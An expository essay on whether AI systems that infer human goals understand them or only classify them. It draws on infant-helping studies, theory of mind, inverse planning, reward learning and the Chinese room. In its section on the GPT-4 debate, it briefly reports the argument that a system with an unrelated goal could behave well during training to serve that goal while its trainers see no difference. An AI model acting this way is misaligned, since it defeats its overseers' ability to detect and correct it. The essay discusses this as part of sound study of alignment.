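# Whether AI systems that model human goals understand them or only classify them

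## What it means to classify, predict and understand a goal

Goal inference is working out a person's goal from their actions, words and situation. People do it all day, mostly without noticing, and AI systems now do it too. A language model (an AI system that learns to continue text and is usually then trained to follow instructions) has to work out what a user wants from a short, often badly worded request, and it often succeeds. Researchers disagree about what this success shows. Some think that a good enough model of why people act is itself understanding. Others think that present systems label behaviour without any such model. Still others think that goals form partly through interaction between people, so an observer who takes no part could not understand them. They disagree partly because "understanding a goal" can mean several things, which an experiment with toddlers helps to distinguish.

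In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) put 24 children aged 18 months in front of a man who ran into difficulties. In one of the ten situations, he carried a stack of magazines to a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors because his hands were full. Children walked over and opened the doors without being asked. Across all the situations, 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at the child, and no child was rewarded or praised for helping.

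The child needs at least a label for what the man is trying to do. A goal is an outcome that a person acts to bring about, either for itself or as a means to something else. The man's goal is to have the magazines inside the cabinet. *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2016) distinguishes this outcome from the state of mind, such as an intention, that directs an action towards it. An observer can therefore name the outcome without thinking about the man's mind. Goal classification goes no further than this. It uses cues to assign behaviour to one of a set of goal labels, with no model of why the goal produces the behaviour. A rule that people with full hands at a closed door want it open would be enough to classify the man's goal.

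Predicting the man's next move may take only a little more. He might put the pile on the floor to free a hand, and an observer who has watched enough people with full hands can expect this from habit. An observer can track preferences in a similar way. A preference, in the ordinary sense, is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them, and people use it to choose their goals. Butterfill and Apperly describe a simpler version in which the observer keeps only a running probability. Each time a woman reaches for a ball when she could have reached for a teddy bear, the observer raises the probability that she will choose the ball, and past some threshold expects her not to reach for the teddy. Such an observer may predict her choices very well without knowing what she likes about the ball.

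Understanding the man's goal would mean knowing why he wants the magazines in the cabinet and what would make him stop wanting it. Such explanations usually involve beliefs (what a person takes to be true) and desires (what a person wants to be true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana, believes there are none left at home, and believes the local grocery store has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading, and arrange to meet him there. They can also work out what he would do if circumstances changed. If a neighbour told him the store had sold out, he would presumably turn back, still wanting a banana. If the neighbour gave him one, he would no longer have the goal. The label "going shopping" supports neither of these conclusions. A causal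 model of a mind does, because it represents how beliefs and desires produce actions and can therefore be used to ask what would happen if one of them were different.

It is unclear how much of this the toddlers had. Warneken and Tomasello did rule out the simplest kind of labelling, in which the bump alone prompts a child to open the doors. In a control version, the man bumped into the same closed doors while trying to lift the magazines on top of the cabinet, and children opened the doors significantly less often. But only 12 children saw each version, and in four of the ten situations children did no more in the experimental version than in the control. A child could also tell the two cabinet scenes apart by how high the man was reaching, without considering what he wanted.

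In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) turned this kind of doubt into a general argument. They suppose that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour and predict from them. For example, a chimpanzee could classify pursed lips and bristling hair as a threat display and expect a charge to follow. An ape that also thinks about minds has to start from the same categories, because nobody sees a mental state directly, so the categories alone might explain whatever it does. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee went for hidden food more readily when a dominant rival had not watched the experimenter hide it. The ape may have reasoned that the rival did not know where the food was, or it may equally have learned that rivals go after food they were facing when it was put down. Povinelli and Vonk argue that more controls of the same sort do not help, because each introduces another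 observable pattern.

Their solution is an experiment in which a chimpanzee first tries on two buckets, a red one that leaves her in total darkness and a blue one that she can see through. She then sees, for the first time, two people with these buckets over their heads. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she cannot have learned to do so by watching how people in buckets behave.

Clarke's *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* collects evidence that people sometimes identify a goal too quickly to have reasoned their way to it. Experienced tennis players react to where a serve is going within 127 milliseconds of the start of the movement. Adults who judge a goal from the speed and grip of a reaching hand seem unaware afterwards that they used those cues. Clarke calls the evidence only suggestive. If it holds up, people classify goals too, so finding a cue-driven shortcut in an AI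 system would not show that the system lacks anything people have. One would also have to find out whether the system has anything besides the shortcut.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff called it a theory in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978) because nobody can observe these states directly and people can use them to make predictions. There are two main accounts of how people do this.

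The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out theory-theory, the view that people rely on general principles about how beliefs, desires and actions connect, and use them as scientists use a theory, to infer the hidden causes of what they see. On this view, the toddler applies to the man at the cabinet something like the principle that people do what they think will get them what they want.

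Simulation theory is the view that people use their own mind as a model of another person's. They imagine being in that person's place, decide what they would do, and attribute that decision to the person. For example, a chess player simulates her opponent when she predicts the next move by imagining she is on the other side and deciding what she would play.

Simulating another mind requires little stored knowledge of psychology, but the simulation's accuracy is limited by how similar the two minds are. This is an obvious concern when one of them is a machine.

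The classic test of theory of mind in children is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In the now-standard version, Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Four-year-olds tend to give the right answer, the basket, while younger children tend to name the box, where the chocolate really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children everywhere go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years, so the younger children are not guessing. Some researchers claim that infants already grasp false beliefs, but this is still disputed.

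*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explains why the task uses a false belief. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child could have predicted where Sally would search just by knowing where the chocolate was, without considering what she believed. Predictions based on Sally's belief and on the chocolate's location differ only when her belief is false.

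A false belief can also make a goal harder to identify. In an example from Butterfill and Apperly, Ayesha wants some chocolate that is behind a green screen, but she thinks it is behind a red one. An observer who ignores her false belief will see her head for the red screen, where there is no chocolate, and conclude that she wants something else.

Bloom and German nonetheless think psychologists have relied on the task too heavily. To pass it, a child must follow a story with two characters, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves no false belief, in which they have to say where a marble is behind a screen while a replica in front of them shows it somewhere else. Failing the task may therefore reveal little about a child's grasp of minds, though they argue that passing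 it is informative. That is fair for a child who has never heard the story, but less safe for a system that has learned from text in which Sally, Anne and the right answer appear repeatedly.

### Four tests

Given these difficulties, a good score on questions about what people want is, by itself, weak evidence that a system understands their goals. Stronger evidence comes from testing whether the system gets the goal right when the usual cue suggests a different one, can say what would change the action or the goal, uses what it knows when dealing with the person, and revises its view when the goal changes.

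In the cabinet control, Sally's basket and the buckets, the cue does not indicate the goal it usually does. Milder cases are common in everyday life. *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) points out that someone reaching for a tap probably wants to turn the water on if it is off, and to turn it off or adjust it if it is running. A child who reaches for a toy car most likely wants to play, unless it is time to tidy up. A system that had learned only the most common pairing of action and goal would be right most of the time, so its average score is a poor guide to whether it understands goals. A better test uses cases where that pairing fails, preferably in situations the system cannot have encountered before.

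Asking how a change in circumstances would affect a person's actions or goals tests a system in a different way. If Jenny's pencil breaks while she is writing, Michael and Christensen note, an onlooker who understands the situation well might expect her to reach for a pen, which changes her action but not her goal. If she learns that the person she is writing to is already at the door, she may abandon the goal itself. A system might predict the first change correctly but not the second, because the first requires knowing only what pencils and pens are for, while the second requires knowing what the letter was for. Since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, a fluent answer is worth checking against what people do when circumstances actually change.

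It also matters how a system uses its model when it deals with somebody. In a 1996 study by Daniela O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds watched an attractive toy being put on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or out of it. When they later asked the parent to get it down, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards it if the parent had been away, though nobody had asked them what the parent knew. Children of this age are too young to cope with the question about Sally, but they adapt what they say to what their listener has seen. Conversely, a system could answer every question about Sally correctly and still explain to its user things the user plainly knows.

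Goals also change, sometimes halfway through an action, and a tally of past choices is then a poor guide. Suppose the woman has reached for the ball twenty times and now wants the teddy because the ball has gone flat. An observer with only the tally will keep expecting the ball for a while, but one who knows that she wanted something to bounce can revise at once. The new goal may also be one that nobody has listed. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes a 2020 program that infers goals, even from plans that fail, by working out which goal would have led a planner to act as the person did (inverse planning). It was right 75% of the time, but on small problems and with a fixed set of goals to choose from.

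How much each test counts depends on how one defines understanding. Someone who equates it with having a causal model will care most about the test of what would change the action or the goal. Someone who thinks people form their goals partly by interacting with one another will give more weight to interaction and revision.

### Understanding a goal and caring about it

The toddlers also chose to help the man, which none of the four tests measures. In *The Development of Altruistic Behavior*, Warneken (2013) separates two ingredients of helping. A child has to detect the gap between what a person wanted and what happened, and then has to want to do something about it. Either can be present without the other. Warneken and Tomasello gave the same tasks to three young chimpanzees, who handed over objects that a human was reaching for but did not reliably help with obstacles such as the cabinet.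 The researchers suspected that the apes were willing to help but could not tell what the human needed. A swindler, by contrast, understands well what his victim wants but has no wish to help her get it.

An argument about language models relies on the same distinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its warnings about advanced AI, wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as its makers had programmed it, and that the program might fit their intentions poorly. He later illustrated this in a talk with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

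In 2023 the writer Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. They had said it was hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does. Barnett said that GPT-4 generally does what people mean even when they word it badly, and that it gives reasonable answers to ethical questions in a form anyone can consult. He concluded that this part of the problem looked easier than MIRI had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected machines to be unable to understand them.

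Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. He held that getting human values into a system's predictions is straightforward in principle, but getting them into its preferences is hard. He had stressed how complicated human wishes are because this makes it harder to give a machine the right preferences. Others on his side argued that preferences are harder to get right because training corrects false beliefs about people, which lead to bad predictions, while a system that wants the wrong things can predict just as well as one that wants the right ones.

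One critic of MIRI's position answered that developers choose what to reward, and can reward decent behaviour as directly as correct facts. Another asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. The reply to the point about reward was that a system with some unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that doing so served that goal, and its trainers would see no difference.

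Much of the dispute was about who had said what years earlier. The two sides were closer on the substance than they sounded, since both accepted that GPT-4 could describe what people value and neither took this as proof that it valued the same things. Barnett's evidence is about understanding, and covers only part of it. A system that follows the intention behind a clumsy instruction gets the goal right even though the cue, here the literal wording, suggests a different one. This does not show whether the system could identify what would make the person drop the goal, or detect that they had dropped it.

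Understanding people's goals is thus separate from caring about them, and a system could pass all four tests and use what it knew to cheat people. The two are easy to confuse in experiments that measure helping. When a system fails to help somebody, the experimenter needs another measure, such as asking the system what the person wants, before attributing the failure to poor understanding.

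## The view that a working model of why people act is understanding

On the working-model view, understanding a person's goals means having a good causal model of why they act, such as one that explains why Steve went to the shop for a banana. An observer can have such a model without being human or ever having had the same desire.

### The intentional stance

Much of the philosophical support for this view comes from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considers how someone might predict a chess computer's moves. A person who has the program could follow its instructions and assume that the machine works as designed, which Dennett calls the design stance. A very patient person could trace the electricity through the circuits, which is the physical stance. Neither is practical against a good chess computer, so a player does better to assume that it will make the most rational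 move, given the goals of chess and its information about the board. This is the intentional stance, which means treating a thing as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible.

A decade later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in *True Believers*. The observer first gives the agent the beliefs it ought to have, roughly the truths that matter to it and that it has had a chance to learn. The observer then adds the desires the agent ought to have, starting with survival, food and comfort and including whatever the agent believes is a means to these. Finally, the observer works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The procedure allows false beliefs and strange desires, but each needs a special explanation of how the agent came to have it.

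Dennett's claim about what this method shows grew stronger. In 1971 he claimed only that the method predicts well, and that its predictions are the same whether we call the computer's states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he held that any system for which the method makes many reliable predictions is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but the only way to confirm it is to see how well the method works, and no further fact inside the head is needed. Dennett was willing to apply the method to clams and thermostats. He admitted that his arguments had so far won few converts.

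His thesis is about the thing being predicted, and the working-model view extends it to the predictor. If having a goal is nothing more than behaving in a pattern that can be described in terms of beliefs and desires, then an observer who has captured that pattern has left out nothing about the goal.

On this view, accurate prediction counts as understanding only if it comes from a model of why people act. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, Dennett compares an ordinary person with a Martian who charts the paths of human affairs without using the intentional stance. The person's forecast comes true despite the many ways those paths branch, which seems marvellous to the Martian because the pattern is visible only in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, asks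 the same of machines. A program that extrapolates a pedestrian's path may be accurate, but it cannot explain why she is crossing the road. Cuzzolin expects a program that can explain this to also do better in rare situations, where there are few past examples to extrapolate from.

### Inverse planning

The intentional stance predicts actions from beliefs and desires. To infer a goal, an observer has to reason backwards from actions. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) turned this inference into a calculation.

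Suppose a woman is standing in a corridor, with goal A three steps to her left and goal B three steps to her right. An observer who knows nothing else about her considers the two goals equally likely. The observer first needs a planner, a procedure that works out how good each action would be for each goal. Suppose each step counts as −1 and she wants A. Stepping left first then has a value of −3, because A is three steps away. Stepping right first has a value of −5, because she has to step back before walking the three steps to A.

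People do not always take the best action, so the next ingredient is a probability for each one:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value)

The number β sets how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 1 and she wants A, the odds of her stepping left are exp(−3) to exp(−5), or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. By symmetry, she steps left with probability 0.12 if she wants B.

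Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(goal | actions) is proportional to P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

After one step to the left, the score is 0.88 × 0.5 for A and 0.12 × 0.5 for B, so the probability of A is 88%. A second step to the left multiplies the scores by the same figures again, because turning round would still add two steps to her route. The scores are now proportional to 0.88 × 0.88 for A and 0.12 × 0.12 for B, so the probability of A is 98%.

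The observer's conclusion depends on both assumptions. If β is 0, she moves at random and the observer learns nothing from her steps, but if β is 2, one step left makes the observer 98% sure she is going to A. If she goes to B nine times out of ten at this hour, one step left raises the probability of A only from 10% to about 45%.

A classifier trained on enough people walking along this corridor could learn the same percentages, but its predictions would differ from the planner's if the situation changed. Suppose a locked door now blocks the corridor on the left, and the only way to A is a detour that starts on the right. The planner recalculates the routes, and a step to the right no longer counts against A. A classifier that has learned to link steps to the right with B will keep predicting B until someone retrains it. Unlike the classifier, the planner can also work out what the woman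 would do if the door were open, and therefore whether opening it would help her.

If she does not know that the door is locked, the observer has to run the planner on the corridor as she believes it to be. Baker and colleagues sketched a version that could do this, but the one they tested assumes that the agent can see everything. It would misjudge Ayesha, who wants chocolate and heads for the wrong screen. The tested version therefore represents how goals produce actions but leaves out beliefs, which a causal model of a mind also needs.

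### Comparisons with human observers

In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues told 16 people that they were watching intelligent aliens, drawn as dots, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it was less likely to want the goal straight beyond the gap. When the wall had no gap, the same path did not make that goal seem less likely. Inverse planning gives the same result for the same reason, since an alien with that goal would probably have taken the short cut.

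Overall, though, the first experiment hardly separated inverse planning from a crude rule. The best planning model, which let the goal change midway, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. The crude rule, that the alien probably wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, while a planning model with a single fixed goal reached only 0.82. The rule failed mainly when the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path made the goal clear.

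The gap widened when people had to predict behaviour in a new situation. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal by up to four routes, then judged which of two paths it would take from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly detoured through the same spot with no obstacle to explain it, they expected it to do so again. A planning model that allowed for stops on the way correlated with their answers at 0.96, compared with 0.54 for the crude rule, which the researchers had extended to make such predictions.

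Goals that concern other people are harder to infer from movement alone. In *Help or Hinder*, also from 2009, Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults a large figure and a small one in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large figure's goal could be to reach one of the objects, or to help or hinder the small figure. In the planning model, a helper counts the small figure's expected reward as its own, minus a penalty for its own moves, and a hinderer counts that reward as a loss. These definitions don't specify any particular movement, so pushing the small figure along, clearing the boulder away and stepping aside can all count as help.

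The rival model used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the figures, and the researchers fitted it directly to the participants' judgements. The planning model still matched those judgements better overall, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.77. The cue model was slightly better at identifying who wanted the flower or the tree, but it scored 0.44 at telling help from hindrance, where the planning model scored 0.73. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to scenes without a moving boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42. When they swapped the two sets of scenes, it fell to 0.36. The working-model view predicts this kind of failure in a system that has only labels.

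The planning model also misjudged a scene in which the large figure nudged the small one a single step towards the flower and then left. People took this as clear evidence of helping, but the model did not, because the small figure was almost there and a rational helper would have saved itself the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with causes they think are hopeless, which their definition cannot explain.

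Failed plans are a harder case still, because the person does not reach her goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the program behind the 75% figure that MIT reported. The program models people as searching a limited number of possibilities, carrying out the partial plan they find, and then planning again. It keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, extends them as new actions arrive, and drops those that no longer fit. MIT CSAIL compares this to watching a friend cook. Once she has made dough, one can stop considering soups and start wondering which pie she will make.

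In one puzzle from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not noticing that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. The program still identifies the blue gem as the agent's goal, because a planner that looks only a few moves ahead would make this mistake. Across ten paths through puzzles of this kind, six of them inefficient or failed, the program's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with those of human observers, compared with 0.51 for an older method. The older method uses the exponential rule from the corridor example, which treats errors as slips in individual steps. When an agent turns back to fetch a key it had overlooked, the older method treats the return as a plausible slip and keeps favouring the wrong gem. Only eight people took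 part in the study, which the researchers call a pilot.

Most of these figures measure agreement with human observers, who may be wrong about what someone wants. They are good evidence that people reason about goals roughly as a planner run in reverse would, at least in mazes, but weaker evidence that such reasoning finds the true goal.

The programs also chose from short lists of three gems, five words, or at most twenty kinds of attack on a computer network. Later work has loosened these limits. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that proposes goals while it watches someone stack lettered blocks. When the block "i" sits on the block "n", for instance, "pink" becomes a candidate word. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) extends inverse planning to situations described in ordinary language.

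### Learning a reward function in order to help

Even a long list of a person's goals leaves out how much she minds getting wet on the way, or whether she would rather be late than rude. Machine-learning researchers represent all of these wants with a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes or actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns how to act. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes how a person acts and infers the reward function.

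Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a short history of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour. The first methods, around 2000, looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume, as in the corridor example, that the probability of a person choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. A machine trained instead to imitate a driver also copies her mistakes, and may fail on a road she has never driven. A machine that has worked out what she cares about can plan for the new road, perhaps better than she would.

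In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a person's goals by watching her, whereas in an assistance game the two act together. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players try to maximize the person's reward function, but at the start only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to watch, ask and sometimes wait, and the person has a reason to make her wishes obvious. In comments to MIT CSAIL, Russell contrasted this with giving the machine a fixed objective. In an assistance game, he said, the machine "knows that it doesn't know what we want".

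The corridor example shows how this affects behaviour. Suppose a robot can unlock the door to A or the door to B. Unlocking the right door has a value of 10 to the woman, unlocking the wrong one has a value of −10, and stopping her to ask subtracts 1. After her first step, the robot gives A a probability of 88%, so unlocking A has an average value of 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10, or 7.6. Asking and then unlocking the right door has a value of 9, so the robot should ask. After her second step, the probability is 98% and the average value of unlocking A rises to about 9.6. This is more than 9, so the robot should unlock A without asking.

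In their standard forms, both methods hold the reward function fixed. The robot can be unsure what the woman wants, but the methods assume that her goal stays the same throughout, whatever the robot does. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find a similar assumption in the usual causal models of agents, which treat what an agent wants as independent of what others decide. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out cases where the woman changes her mind halfway along the corridor or wants A only because the robot suggested it.

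### Telling wants from mistakes

Every calculation so far began with a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing how well the person plans. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. The observer still has to divide her behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into action and includes all her biases.

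Many divisions reproduce the behaviour exactly. Perhaps the woman in the corridor wants to reach A and plans perfectly. Or perhaps she wants above all to avoid A and plans perfectly badly, always choosing the action that serves her wishes worst. She walks to A either way. In symbols, let p be a planner, R a reward function and p(R) the behaviour that results. Define the perverse planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

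(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two minus signs cancel in every situation. It is also possible that she wants nothing and moves by fixed habit, or that her only wish at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that these alternatives, though they sound absurd, cannot be dismissed by choosing the simplest explanation, as one normally would in science. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The fixed habit is probably simpler than either, because it requires only a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how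 much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are more complex, but they present this as a conjecture, and the point about minus signs does not depend on it.

This is a problem for the working-model view. Given the woman's current desires, the sensible and the perverse model predict the same actions in all circumstances, including what she would do if someone locked a door. But they imply different ways to help her, since a friend would take her to A if the sensible model were right and keep her away from it if the perverse one were. They also make different predictions about what she would do if she came to want B. A good planner would turn round, while a perverse one would stay as far from B as possible. But nobody can change her desires while leaving her planning as it was. Asking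 her does not help either, because an answer is also an action, and a perverse planner would choose the wrong one.

Successful prediction is therefore not enough to make a model good. Dennett's procedure avoids the perverse model only because the observer starts by assuming perfect rationality, revises downward where necessary, and attributes the desires that an agent ought to have. The observer therefore never considers an agent who wants the opposite of everything she pursues. The observer starts with this rule rather than learning it by watching the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rules normative assumptions. Dennett remarked that irrationality raises especially knotty problems of interpretation, but he set them aside.

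Nobody seriously thinks the woman always does the opposite of what she wants, but milder versions of the problem are common. A man might mean to be asleep by eleven but watch videos until one, ten nights in a row. If a program uses the probabilities from the corridor example, it assumes that a man who wants to sleep stays up by mistake 12% of the time. The chance of his doing so ten times in a row is then less than one in a billion, while the chance that a man who prefers the videos stays up all ten nights is about 28%. The program will therefore assign a probability close to 1 to his preferring the videos.

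That conclusion may be right, but the program reached it by assuming that mistakes are random and independent, and a bad habit is neither. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine* acknowledges that the exponential rule, which it also uses, covers only deviations that are not systematic. Tan Zhi-Xuan told MIT CSAIL that AI systems that don't account for mistakes might take people's failure to achieve their higher goals as evidence that they never had those goals.

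### Mistaking means for ends

An observer can also misunderstand a person who plans perfectly well. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She makes the same choice whether she likes the taste of vegetables or dislikes it and eats them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

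This mistake can be disastrous, though it can look harmless because a machine that values the means seems likely to work towards the end as well. Marklund and colleagues describe a simple example. A machine spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward. Occasionally it reaches an intermediate state, which gives a reward of -1. From there it can move on to the real goal, which gives a large reward, before returning to the waiting state.

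If the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 20, going round the whole loop earns 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step. Suppose the machine has wrongly learned from people's choices that the intermediate state is worth +1 in itself, because people were always keen to get there. By that reckoning, staying in the state earns 1 a step and the loop earns only about 0.21, so the machine stays there for ever. It actually loses 1 a step, the worst average that any behaviour could produce. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough.

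Marklund and colleagues also explain how a machine could make this mistake. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. The learning method assumes that people compare only what happens within each stretch. If people also consider what each stretch is likely to lead to, as they reasonably might, the method attributes the value of the end to the means. They prove that when each stretch is a single step, the learned reward for a state equals the value of everything the person expects to follow from it, apart from a constant. This holds even with unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not help.

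Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which Marklund and colleagues discuss. A program learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function based on human feedback. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and its conditions are strict because the real goal has to be hard to revisit and the means easy to repeat. Still, many worthwhile goals are like this. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder. It earns credit each time the patient resists a compulsion for a minute and nothing more once the patient is cured, so it never moves on to longer exercises.

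Even when a model identifies a person's goal correctly, exactly what the person wants may remain in doubt. Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. It may want this piece or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or save it for later. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective fact about the system. That seems too strong for at least some of these doubts, because an experimenter can swap the cheese for another piece and see whether the mouse still comes. Such observations can narrow down the goal, though there will always be another distinction to test. No observation, however, could rule out the perverse planner.

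### What assumptions about planning can settle

Defenders of the working-model view can reply that people also rely on assumptions they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that their result applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. A program with suitable assumptions could dismiss the perverse planner as quickly as a person does.

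One example is the program for failed plans, which assumes that people try to reach their goals efficiently but plan only a limited distance ahead. This assumption rules out perverse planners but allows for honest mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the program on puzzles that five people had solved, with 30 attempts from each. Three-quarters of the way through an attempt, the goal it rated most likely was correct 79% of the time in a puzzle with gems and 73% of the time in one with lettered blocks. The researchers knew the true goals, so these figures are stronger evidence than agreement with other observers would be. Owain Evans and colleagues have gone further and inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness. In principle, modelling people as choosing with the future in mind could similarly remedy the confusion of means with ends. Marklund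 and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the two perfectly, and in their example even a small error is enough to cause problems.

The reply is good, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. No amount of a person's behaviour gives an observer everything needed to understand her. Two models can predict her equally well while only one is right about what she wants, so a defender can no longer say that successful prediction shows that a model understands her. One could insist, with Dennett, that there is no further fact about what she wants, and that the rationality assumption is part of what it means to want something. That answers the case of the perverse planner but helps less with the man and his videos, where two reasonable observers could both assume that he is broadly rational and still disagree about whether he wants to sleep.

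The assumptions can also be wrong, and the model may then be confidently wrong. People do not fully agree on them either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. A further question is whether a machine has to take its assumptions from human psychology or could find others that work as well.

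The defensible view is more modest than the one Dennett's thesis suggested. An observer understands someone's goals if it has a causal model that predicts their actions well and rests on roughly correct assumptions about how they plan. Unlike language models, the programs described here have a planner that researchers wrote by hand, which lets them meet part of that standard in small worlds.

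## The view that AI systems match patterns instead of modelling minds

The pattern-matching view holds that present AI systems link cues to answers without a causal model of minds, so they do not understand what people want, even if they often guess it correctly. Most people who hold this view agree with the working-model view about what understanding requires, but doubt that language models meet that requirement. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, quote a 2023 remark by Tomer Ullman, one of the psychologists behind the helping-and-hindering experiment. He wrote that it is difficult to know what is inside a language model, but "it's probably not Theory-of-Mind".

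In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, as a warning. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof. A psychologist eventually found that the horse got the answers right without doing arithmetic, by stopping when the questioner's posture changed slightly.

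The claim that AI systems match patterns instead of modelling minds is about particular systems, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. According to an older, broader philosophical argument, running a program could never amount to understanding.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, responds to a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about short stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program of this kind can answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not include this detail. Some researchers concluded that such a machine literally understood the story.

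Searle imagined himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for correlating them. When more Chinese symbols arrive, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to send back. He doesn't know that the writing includes a story and questions about it, or that he is sending back the answers. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the story. Since he does everything a computer would do in running the program, Searle concluded that running a program does not produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this from his broader conclusion that human minds are not computer-like systems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he accepted that computers can usefully simulate minds, as they simulate the weather.

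The main objection to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only one component, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. Critics in The New York Review of Books quoted his remark that only someone "in the grip of an ideology" would find it plausible that a person together with "bits of paper" understood Chinese. But a rule book that could answer any question about any story would be unimaginably large, and intuitions about ordinary bits of paper may be a poor guide to it.

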